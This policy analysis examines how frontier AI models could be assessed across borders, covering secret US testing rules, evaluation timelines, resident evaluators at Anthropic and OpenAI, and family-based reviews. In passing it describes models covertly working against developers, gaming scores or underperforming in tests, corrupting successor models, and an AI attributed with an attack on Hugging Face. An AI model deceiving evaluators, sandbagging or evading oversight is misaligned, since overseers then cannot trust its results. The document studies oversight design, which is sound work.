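The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but it did not publish the text. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that allied governments were among those waiting to see the rules. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy with the secrecy. The text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) whether the framework prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

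Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

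Late submission gives reviewers better evidence because they see nearly the same model and safeguards that will be released. But little of the review can then overlap with training, so the developer waits for almost the whole review.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it. It recommends that federally funded research centres act as outside assessors and that the government publish criteria for trusted partners. The centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, so the extra step should add little time. Outside assessment would make the results more credible to American companies. Foreign governments would gain less from it because the centres work under contract to the US Department of Defense.

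A fast national review can also displace foreign ones. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organisations had access. The newspaper said this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes British fears that only Washington would review frontier models in future.

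### What evaluators can learn in a month

Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, which is 28 calendar days if there are no public holidays. The American order allows almost the same time, 30 days, but as a maximum. According to AEF-1, a 2025 evaluation standard quoted in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, evaluators often need at least 20 business days for substantially novel systems. All three periods cover only testing and include no time for another state to respond.

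If the tests already exist, evaluators can use 28 days to run many of them at once, compare the model with its predecessors and try to break its safeguards. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 chips, a common type of AI processor, for automated attacks against GPT-5.6's safeguards. About 1,040 of these chips running continuously could do that much work in 28 days. Automated testing is therefore limited more by money and computing power than by time.

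Designing a new test is harder to speed up, which is why Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Testing long-running behaviour is harder still. If evaluators have four weeks and need the last one to analyse their results, they can watch a model work for at most three weeks, with no time to repeat the test after a fix. More computers would let them run more tests at once but would not show how the model behaves in a fourth week of work.

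Rare failures are also easy to miss. If a model behaves well in all 1,000 test runs, evaluators can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails in fewer than about three runs in 1,000, even if the tests perfectly resemble real use. That could still mean up to about 3,000 failures in a million uses. A month of testing is therefore much better at showing that a model can do something dangerous, which takes one clear success, than at showing that it never will.

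Interactions among many agents, or between a model and other tools, create more combinations than anyone can test. OpenAI acknowledges that no evaluation can cover every product configuration or multi-step attack. Unexpected behaviour also takes time to explain. *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* reports that on 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that month's attack on its systems, and that OpenAI identified its own AI as the attacker five days later. In early August, OpenAI was still releasing technical details. If something similar happened in the third week of a 30-day review, the deadline would probably pass before anyone understood the cause.

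### An illustrative 45-day procedure

The table sketches how an expedited assessment between states might work. No treaty or government has proposed this timetable. The standstill covers any release outside the developer, including to trusted partners, and lasts until the decision on day 45.

| Day | Step | How it saves time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The state of origin sends every other state a short notice in a standard form, and testing begins | Notice does not wait for the full assessment |
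| 1–7 | Other states say whether they want to take part | A state that does not answer drops out of this review |
| 1–28 | The state of origin tests the model and its safeguards for 20 business days | Testing overlaps with the replies |
| 29–30 | It sends the results and the proposed safeguards to the participating states | Machine translation replaces most manual translation |
| 31–40 | Participating states study the results and comment | Ten days replace the usual one to six months |
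| 41–45 | All participating states consult together, and the state of origin decides and gives reasons | One joint meeting replaces many separate ones |

A 45-day assessment would be slightly shorter than the median gap of 49 days between one developer's releases. At Epoch AI's estimated rate of progress, the best models would improve by less than two points on its index in that time, compared with about seven during a six-month standstill. If testing started on a nearly finished checkpoint 28 days before the developer completed the model, the developer would have to wait only 17 days after completing it.

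The sketch leaves out public hearings and a detailed comparison of alternatives. It also leaves little time for changes to the model. The Fable 5 repair took 18 days from the start of the export controls to their removal, so a comparable repair that began on day 45 would delay the decision until day 63. A treaty could limit such extensions to cases where the state of origin accepts that a safeguard needs changing, so that an affected state could not prolong the wait by repeating its objections.

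An urgency clause modelled on article 19 could let defenders use the model from day 0. The state of origin would have to declare the urgency, name the kinds of organisation receiving access and consult any state that requested it. Defenders in affected states should also be eligible, because otherwise the clause would protect only the state that invoked it.

### Which step breaks first

Translation is the least serious of the likely problems. A standard form keeps the notice short, machine translation can handle most of the technical results within two days, and certified translations of the legal documents could follow.

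Secrecy could stop the procedure on day 0. The American threshold is classified, so even a notice that a model had crossed it might reveal something the government wanted to protect. A notice to every state would also reach rivals and governments with their own hacking programmes. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the American preview as giving the US government exclusive access before anyone else. Notifying other states on the day testing began would undo that order of access.

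The British case suggests that an assessor may not get access even when language and skill are no obstacle. The AI Security Institute works in English and had tested Mythos Preview quickly, yet it reportedly received no early access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's reasons are unknown and may have been commercial or political rather than a matter of secrecy, but a shorter deadline would not have helped in any of these cases.

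A two-level notice might reduce the problem. Every state would receive a description of the danger and the planned safeguards, but only states with secure facilities would receive the technical details. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scale for techniques that bypass safeguards, which could serve as a model for the description sent to every state. The scale scores a technique on how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. A government could share those scores without revealing the technique.

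But the recipients would have to trust the scores, and even well-informed parties can disagree about them. Anthropic considered the Fable 5 bypass minor, while the US government thought it serious enough to cut off every foreign user. An affected state that saw only the scores could not tell who was right.

Even if the information arrives, many governments have few people who could check a frontier model's test results in ten days, and a silence rule would let the release proceed if they did not respond. These governments could still comment usefully on their own countries' vulnerabilities. A government could report that its hospitals run software the model can attack, ask for early access to the model for the people who maintain that software, or request a delay until they have patched it. It could do this without testing the model, but its officials would already need to know which systems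 the hospitals use.

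## Standing assessment

In a standing assessment, a permanent body or resident team evaluates models without starting afresh for each one. Contracts, access, security clearance and test tools are in place before the model exists, and the assessors already know how the developer works. This removes much of the preparation that an expedited assessment has no time for. Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to host resident evaluators in late 2026. Early results are informative, but the companies largely decide how much of the evidence anyone else sees. Anthropic has refused to give a British parliamentary committee the evidence it withheld.

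### What a permanent arrangement saves

Assessors can spend a lot of time learning about a developer. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that tested GPT-5.5, reviewed the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), SecureBio received the unedited text and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 questions over two months. That is longer than the typical gap between one developer's releases. A team that had already spent a year at the company would know many of the answers.

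Standing assessment can take several forms. A resident evaluator works inside the developer's offices and can follow a model's development. A permanent review body, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, has its own staff and its own tests, and it receives models from several developers. A developer can also report its overall risk on a fixed schedule, regardless of what it has released, and outsiders review each report.

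Anthropic's risk reports of February and August 2026 show how assessment on a calendar works. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report that rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research "very low". It found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public text. The calendar therefore led to a correction, but the review covered models only up to Claude Opus 4.6 and appeared on 8 May, three weeks after Anthropic had released Opus 4.7.

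Resident evaluators can start earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model, one with aims its developer did not intend, might also corrupt its successor during internal deployment. The risk also depends partly on the developer's monitoring, which nobody can examine by testing the model alone. Apollo had an interest in this argument because it was preparing to become a resident evaluator, and OpenAI took it on as one seven weeks later. But the argument also addresses the main objection to a standstill before public release, which is that the review comes after the most dangerous period has begun.

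### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members have company computers, desks and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment risk. It withholds customer data and legally privileged information. It also normally withholds its models' architecture, because METR works with other developers and could leak it by accident.

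METR can publish its analysis of risks, incidents and safeguards without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can demand redactions only in categories fixed in advance, such as confidential intellectual property, but it makes the final decision on what falls into them. As 春夏冬 explains, METR can then state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified and what access it had. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

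On 16 November, OpenAI announced narrower agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the scope of several of the agreements.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and probably its monitoring systems afterwards |
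| Transluce, a non-profit research lab | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and attempts to game the scoring |
| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Training runs, mainly so that OpenAI's researchers can find and correct faults |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on every request for more access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing. The team will test at least one internal-only model but may not publish any results about such models. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

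Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-like access in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

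The pilots are also short. Transluce's lasts six weeks, while Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. A temporary team saves preparation time only if it returns for later models with its tools and knowledge intact. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

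Both companies connect their programmes to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. According to Anthropic, companies pledged in the accord to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's programme plausibly meets this pledge, though it falls short of Altman's promise. If so, the accord allows very different levels of access. A pledge by companies to use auditors does not oblige the United States to share the auditors' findings with other states.

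### What deep access to Anthropic revealed

The best available test of what residence can produce is METR's November assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The test is imperfect because METR began work in August, before Anthropic announced its October terms. METR says Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, a broader right than it has under those terms.

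METR used internal data to detect an acceleration that is barely visible in public models. It could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic also said there that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it sounded more certain than the private one.

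Despite Anthropic's heavy redactions, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Its table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss shows readers where the gaps are. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another government might accept an honest assessor's summary of evidence that points clearly one way, but it would want its own experts to see evidence this ambiguous.

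Anthropic does not always use its right to redact. On 20 October, METR published a critical review of another part of the August report. Anthropic could have blocked the review but cut nothing from it. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low in July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have reliably detected a high risk. According to 春夏冬, examples in the private report persuaded METR that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume, and METR recommended publishing four of the withheld items.

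An affected state would learn more from the reasoning behind a "low" risk rating than from the rating itself, because the reasoning helps show how long the rating will hold. If a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability, the rating could go out of date within weeks, since the next model may have that ability. The rating should last longer if strong monitoring is what keeps the risk low.

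### Whether developers act on what evaluators find

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the researchers found no public record of a specific and proportionate response that the company attributed to the finding, such as a new safeguard or access restriction. Governments took up 40 of the wider set of 211 safety findings in some form, but took binding action in only one case.

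These figures probably understate how often companies respond, because a developer may correct a fault without announcing it or crediting the evaluator. Resident evaluators could see such corrections. The reports in the study also predate the resident programmes of late 2026, so they provide a baseline for those programmes but no evidence of their success.

Better access does not by itself make a developer act. The Belfer Center recommends formal mechanisms for response, verification and follow-up, like those in food, drug and transport regulation. The Espoo procedure includes a modest version of this by requiring the state of origin to take comments into account and give reasons for its decision. A treaty could similarly require a written answer to each serious finding a resident team makes, and a date for the team to check the correction.

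### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its resident evaluators to the examiners whom banking regulators place inside the largest banks. The comparison is apt in several ways. A bank, like an AI developer, knows more about its own risks than outsiders do, and the public may suffer if it fails. Examiners who are present all year can notice trouble before a scheduled report, and those who visit several banks can compare them. METR can already make some comparisons between developers because its February and March 2026 exercise covered four of them.

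But a bank examiner acts for a public authority that has the legal power to demand records and order a bank to change its conduct, and the bank cannot end the arrangement because it dislikes the findings. METR's access to Anthropic rests on a contract. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not a meaningful check, because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, and METR has too few staff and too little independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

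Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, which at least prevent the company from blocking publication of METR's findings. Bank examiners' findings, by comparison, are mostly confidential. Publicity can embarrass a company into acting but cannot compel it to. Legislation could provide the power to compel action, and Amodei lists embedded evaluators among five principles for a future law on frontier AI.

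Funding is another difference, though industry money does not necessarily rule out independence. American national banks pay for much of their supervision through compulsory fees, which they cannot withhold from an examiner they dislike. Anthropic thinks the money for evaluators should eventually come from a pooled fund or from governments. Neither source exists yet, so it pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work. METR depends less on a single developer's fees, and reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

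The comparison also assumes that assessors know what to measure. Bank examiners can check accounts against established rules. But as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore wants the evidence made public so that researchers can develop standards before anyone relies on auditors' private judgement. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, similarly says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

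A bank examiner has a mandate to protect a particular public. METR has no such mandate from any country. A law of the kind Amodei proposes would give evaluators one from the United States, but other affected countries would need a separate right to receive the evaluators' findings.

### Making a standing assessment transboundary

Without such a right, another state can expect its requests to be refused, as a dispute in London shows. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic on 27 November for the unredacted METR assessment. Pip White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused. In White (2026), *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, the company accepts that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. It says it withheld the information because it was commercially sensitive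 and could help other developers go faster.

Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, pointed out that a reason for withholding evidence from the public does not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. The committee represents Parliament, not the government, so this was not a consultation between states. But Britain is a close US ally with an experienced testing institute, and most other affected states would have less influence over the company.

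The simplest remedy would be to send summaries to other states. A resident team could write a confidential version of each report for designated institutes abroad, in addition to the public one. Banking also has a precedent for this. Supervisors from the countries where a large bank operates meet in "supervisory colleges", where the bank's home supervisor shares its findings. For AI, the contracts would have to change first. Under Transluce's present terms, a foreign government would learn nothing from the published report about internal models, the ones it would most want to know about before release.

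Joint teams would give affected states direct knowledge, because they would include staff from foreign institutes who could question the developer's employees and judge ambiguous evidence for themselves. METR has already shared one such task with Redwood Research, when an employee from each spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. Governments would find joint assessments harder to arrange. More than a hundred states cannot each send an expert, so regions might have to take turns. The state of origin would also want to reject experts of some nationalities. An order like the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models would immediately exclude a joint team's foreign members.

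With a shared international assessor, each state would not need its own expert. The network of AI safety institutes in the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend would have a similar role. An international assessor could also work without that network's power to pause development, by reporting the same facts to every member state. Placing six people with each of six leading developers would require 36 residents, about half as many people as Microsoft assigned to GPT-5 alone. Trust is therefore a bigger obstacle than staff numbers, because American and Chinese developers would each have to admit a body that also worked inside their rivals.

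Such a body would also attract spies, because it would hold the secrets of several developers. METR had two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information either time. A permanent international body would need much stronger protection. The risk would be lower if residents read files only on the developer's own computers.

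Governments are discussing some of the groundwork for standing assessment. In *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), a written parliamentary question and answer, the British government says it will put AI safety at the top of the agenda when it chairs the G20. Its AI Security Institute will publish details of new international technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Common standards would help assessors in different countries reach comparable results, but the government does not mention an international assessor in its answer.

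### Whether residents could replace consultation

The case for replacing consultation with a standing assessment is strongest for joint teams. Consultation is partly meant to let an affected state influence a project while its design can still change. A foreign expert inside the company could raise a concern during training, months before a formal notice would arrive. With a new model every seven weeks, a continuing conversation might also achieve more than dozens of separate exchanges between foreign ministries. The state of origin and affected states could then consult once a year on the safeguards that apply to all of a developer's models.

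However, evaluators are experts in models and have no authority to accept a risk on behalf of a country. METR can report that the risk of catastrophe is low, but a government must decide whether it is low enough for its own people. Resident evaluators at a laboratory in California would also know little about the software that foreign hospitals use. In Neil Craik's view of consultation, the state of origin owes an explanation to the states it may endanger, so it cannot fulfil that duty by explaining itself to a contractor.

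The objections are convincing where evaluators only send reports. They are weaker for a joint team whose foreign members can speak for their governments, but few states could have such a member at every developer. For most states, a standing assessment would shorten consultation by supplying the facts for it. In the 45-day procedure sketched earlier, residents could finish most of the testing during training, leaving about 17 days for sharing results, comments and a decision.

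Even with that saving, residents could not study every model as thoroughly as METR assessed Anthropic. That assessment took eleven weeks, long enough for a typical developer to release at least one new model. Residents could spend most of their time on the developer's monitoring and training methods, which change more slowly, and run a standard set of tests on each new model. If those tests showed that a model in training could break into hospital networks, other governments would still have to decide whether to ask for a stronger safeguard, early access for their defenders or a later release, and they could do so only if the resident team were free to tell them the results.

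## Reviewing model families instead of single releases

A model family is a group of models with a common base or design. Governments could assess a whole family once, within stated limits, and repeat the full assessment only when a new member falls outside those limits. Models inside the limits would need only a short check. On a rough count, such a rule would have cut the full assessments of new OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in the first half of 2026 from eight to three. However, the short check could miss a harmful change that the limits don't measure. In three recent cases where models from the same developer differed in an important way, a well-designed family review would probably have caught two of the differences before release and missed one.

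### Precedents in environmental law

A government that plans a motorway network can study the effects of the whole network before it fixes the route of each road. Environmental lawyers call this strategic assessment. In Kyiv in 2003, states added the United Nations' *Protocol on Strategic Environmental Assessment* to the Espoo Convention. The Protocol requires strategic assessment for official plans and programmes in fields such as energy, transport and telecommunications if they set the framework for approving later projects and are likely to have significant environmental effects.

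Under the Kyiv Protocol, the state of origin notifies affected states as early as possible before it adopts a plan. It sends them the draft, the environmental report and a timetable for comments. An affected state that has not been notified can ask to be. Once the plan is in force, the state of origin must monitor its effects to spot unforeseen harm early. If it later makes a minor modification to the plan, it decides whether the change needs a new assessment, either case by case or by listing types of change in advance.

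A family review for AI could copy most of this, but there are two difficulties. The Protocol covers only plans that legislation requires and that an authority prepares or adopts, so a company's private schedule of future models would not count. A government would first have to require developers to submit their plans for approval. The Protocol also leaves the duties under the Espoo Convention intact. A power station in an approved energy plan still needs its own transboundary assessment if it may cause significant harm abroad, though the strategic assessment can make that later study narrower.

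American law has a similar technique called tiering, in which a federal agency studies a broad programme and refers to that study when it assesses a particular project. Under a 2023 amendment to the National Environmental Policy Act, the agency can rely on the broad study for five years without reviewing it again, unless substantial new circumstances or information affect the analysis. After that, it must re-evaluate the study and its assumptions before using it. An expiry date is useful in any set of limits because the re-evaluation it requires catches gradual changes that nobody reported. Five years would be far too long for frontier AI because, at the recent pace, it would span about eight large steps in capability.

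The Espoo Convention has a rule for reopening an assessment. It treats a "major change" to an existing activity like a new activity, but does not define the term. UNECE asked states how they had interpreted it between 2003 and 2005.

| State | What counted as a major change |
|---|---|
| Croatia | A 30 per cent change |
| Estonia | A change that required an amended development consent |
| Norway | A change that exceeded the criteria in the convention's list of activities |
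| United Kingdom | The result of a screening, which followed whenever a change exceeded legal thresholds |
| Germany | A change above legal thresholds, or the result of case-by-case screening |
| Bulgaria | The result of case-by-case screening, with set criteria and talks between the developer and the authority |

A percentage threshold is easy to check and lets developers know whether a change crosses it, but it also gives them a reason to stop just short. If each change counted separately, a developer could enlarge a plant by 25 per cent five times and roughly triple its size without a new assessment. Bulgaria's method would catch unusual changes more reliably, but it takes longer and two governments could reach different answers. The British method suits AI best because it uses a number to decide which changes officials must examine, and the officials then use their judgement to reach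 a conclusion.

### Rules for AI and medical software

The EU already has a rule of this kind for AI. In their chapter on safety and security, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, reduce the duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, a model has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm in question.
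- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a model could be exempt from the full procedure for biological weapons but still need it for cyberattacks. The reference model must normally have passed a full assessment, and the European AI Office must have received the report on it. Models already on the market when the code came out in July 2025 can also serve as references without a full assessment under the code, provided there are no other reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable. That exception was probably practical at the time, but a model that never had a full assessment under the code is a weak basis for reviewing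 a whole family.

A developer whose model qualifies for a given risk does not have to arrange outside evaluation for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer also does not have to update its report every six months. The developer still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks and justify the comparison to the AI Office.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates the rule with three Claude models that a developer trains at the same time and plans to release together. If the developer can show that Opus, the largest, is safe and gives Sonnet and Haiku similar safeguards, it has very little extra to do for the smaller two. The rule saves the most work in cases like this. It saves much less for a successor that outperforms every earlier model, as frontier releases usually do, because the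 developer can reuse only the parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

The code's rules on updating reports are closer to what a family review needs. A developer must state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its case for safety would no longer hold, and update the report if one of them occurs. Other grounds for an update include a material change in the model's abilities, tools or uses, and a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model. A developer that deliberately changes a model must complete a new assessment before putting the changed version on the market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this duty as applying before a "significant update". Officials will have to interpret "significant" much as the Espoo states had to interpret "major".

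The EU is in effect an affected party, because most of the developers are foreign. It gets information directly from companies that want access to its market, without waiting for the American government to notify it. But a developer may deliver its report on the day the model goes on sale, or in some cases up to 15 business days later if it supplies an interim report. The AI Office therefore learns a lot about the model but gets no time to comment before release.

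The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had to solve a similar problem, because manufacturers of AI medical devices want to retrain their models often. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can get approval for future changes along with the device. The manufacturer describes the changes it plans, how it will develop and test them, the results they must achieve to pass, and their likely benefits and risks. Under the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, it can then make any change consistent with the approved plan without a further application. The FDA may require the manufacturer to report if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

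A maker of software that detects tumours, for instance, could plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner and promise to release the update only if it missed no more tumours than before. A frontier developer cannot describe its next model so precisely, because it discovers many of the model's abilities by testing. It could still commit to running particular tests and to seeking a new review if the results exceeded agreed levels.

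Small changes could add up under such a plan. The FDA's 2024 version of the guidance, which the 2025 text replaced, guards against this. A manufacturer that uses an approved device as the standard of comparison for a new one must use the approved device as it was before any changes under the plan.

Wang compares frontier models with a fixed baseline, the last model to finish its waiting period. Once any checkpoint in a family is substantially more capable than that baseline, the rule applies to the whole family, including checkpoints from the middle of training. A developer that wrongly claims its family is exempt would face a penalty, and a minimum capability level would exclude harmless models. However, the test determines only when scrutiny starts. Each checkpoint still has its own waiting period, so one review cannot cover several models.

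The public releases of early 2026 show how the choice of baseline affects which models need a full assessment. Suppose a rise of three points on Epoch AI's capability index triggered a full assessment, and each developer's best model of 2025 had already had one. Eight releases by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google beat their developers' previous bests. If governments compared each of these with its immediate predecessor, only Claude Opus 4.6 would need an assessment. If they instead compared each model with the last one they had fully assessed, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 would need one too. GPT-5.5 gained 2.4 points on the model before it, but 4.9 on OpenAI's best model of 2025.

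If three of every eight releases needed a full assessment, the six developers in the earlier example would need about 17 a year instead of 45. The ten assessment teams could handle that number, so the queue would disappear. However, the ratio comes from only eight releases, and the other 28 models a year would still need short checks. The index is also too imprecise to detect a three-point change reliably, so a real rule would have to use other limits.

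### How to draw the limits

**Shared base weights** are the easiest limit to verify. The base weights are a model's weights at the end of pretraining, and an auditor could identify them by their hash. But post-training can greatly change what a model does while the base stays the same, so a developer could avoid a new review by continuing to build on one base. The limit can also put similar models in different families. A new model trained to imitate an old one's answers may have similar abilities but share no weights with it.

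**Training compute** has the advantage that a developer can declare it before training starts. A family might cover all versions that use up to 30 per cent more compute than the assessed model, counted from that model so that small increases add up. A developer could evade the limit by leaving out the compute it spent on generating training data or on failed runs. The limit would also not capture improvements from more efficient training methods or from letting a finished model work longer on each problem. The EU code lists the latter among the changes that may require a new report.

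**Capability scores** come closest to what other states worry about. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of twelve published company policies set capability thresholds, so many developers have experience with capability tests. However, thresholds cover only the dangers that someone thought to list. According to METR's summary, Anthropic's policy in March 2025 covered weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, but not cyberattacks. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's ability to attack software.

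A test also stops working as a limit once models reach the top score, because a better model cannot score any higher. A developer that wanted to keep a new model within an existing family could choose such tests, or give the model poor tools during testing so that it did badly. Outside evaluators would have to choose some of the tests and replace them as models improved.

Safeguards belong among the limits because, as Amodei points out, whether people can misuse a system depends on its safeguards and how developers test them. A promise to keep "the same safeguards" would be too vague, since a developer could keep a filter but make it less strict. Governments would do better to specify a result, such as the share of attacks the filter blocks in a standard test. Safeguards can also fail without any change by the developer. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards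 within days of its release, and a family review should treat such a discovery as a change to the model.

**Permitted uses** cover who may use the model, which tools it can control and whether the developer uses it to build other models. Foreign officials could check much of this without a laboratory. A developer could evade the limit by describing the uses so broadly that nothing falls outside them. People may also use a model in ways its developer never planned, such as running a water system, so checking the limit requires evidence of actual use as well as the terms of service.

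Because each limit misses something, a model should no longer count as part of its family once it exceeds any one of them. Someone has to decide whether it has, and the developer, who knows the model best, also has the strongest reason to keep it in the family. Wang's penalty would deter false claims only if someone could detect them, and resident evaluators are well placed to do so. An affected state should be able to request a new review, as it can request notification under the Kyiv Protocol.

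### Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, November 2026). Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

If reviewers defined the family only by base weights or training compute, they would treat the two models as identical. With a limit on safeguards or permitted uses, they would see the difference immediately, and Anthropic announced that difference anyway. Reviewers using such a limit in a family review would therefore have found the difference before release.

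Deciding which version to assess is harder. Under the EU code, an assessment of a "model" normally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including any with few or no safeguards. But when a developer claims that one model is as safe as another, the comparison is between single versions. Fable could qualify as being as safe as a fully assessed Mythos, though the reverse is unlikely because Mythos's weaker safeguards make it easier to misuse.

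Assessors should therefore measure the abilities of the less protected version, then examine each version's safeguards and access rules. This also prepares governments in case the safeguards fail, since a user who bypassed all of Fable's safeguards would have something close to Mythos. An affected state could accept the shared test results once and focus on who receives Mythos, including whether its own hospitals and software companies can apply.

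### GPT-6 Astra and the simulated network

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported a much larger difference in ability in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. GPT-6 Astra took over the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public about two months before Astra, had never succeeded. A real attack on a well-defended company would be harder, because in this test the institute had switched off Astra's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start.

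Grouping every OpenAI model within a few points on a general index into one family might have missed this change, but a limit on cyber capability would have caught it. OpenAI began warning publicly about Astra's cyber risk in August, and those warnings could have prompted regulators to reopen a family review before the model was released.

The institute's own result appeared on 1 December, too late for that purpose. Governments that wanted to use this network as a limit would have needed access to Astra before its launch. They would also get earlier warning from a test that records how far a model gets, rather than only whether it takes over the whole network, because a model that had completed most of the attack might need only a small improvement to finish it.

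Like GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra never failed on the network. For cyber risk, it could have stayed in the same family and inherited the same warnings and safeguards. But with no failures to compare, the test could no longer show whether GPT-6.2 Astra was more dangerous. Evaluators could then compare the cost of each attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's median was $168, and a sharp drop could let many more people afford the same attack.

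### Covert underperformance on safety research

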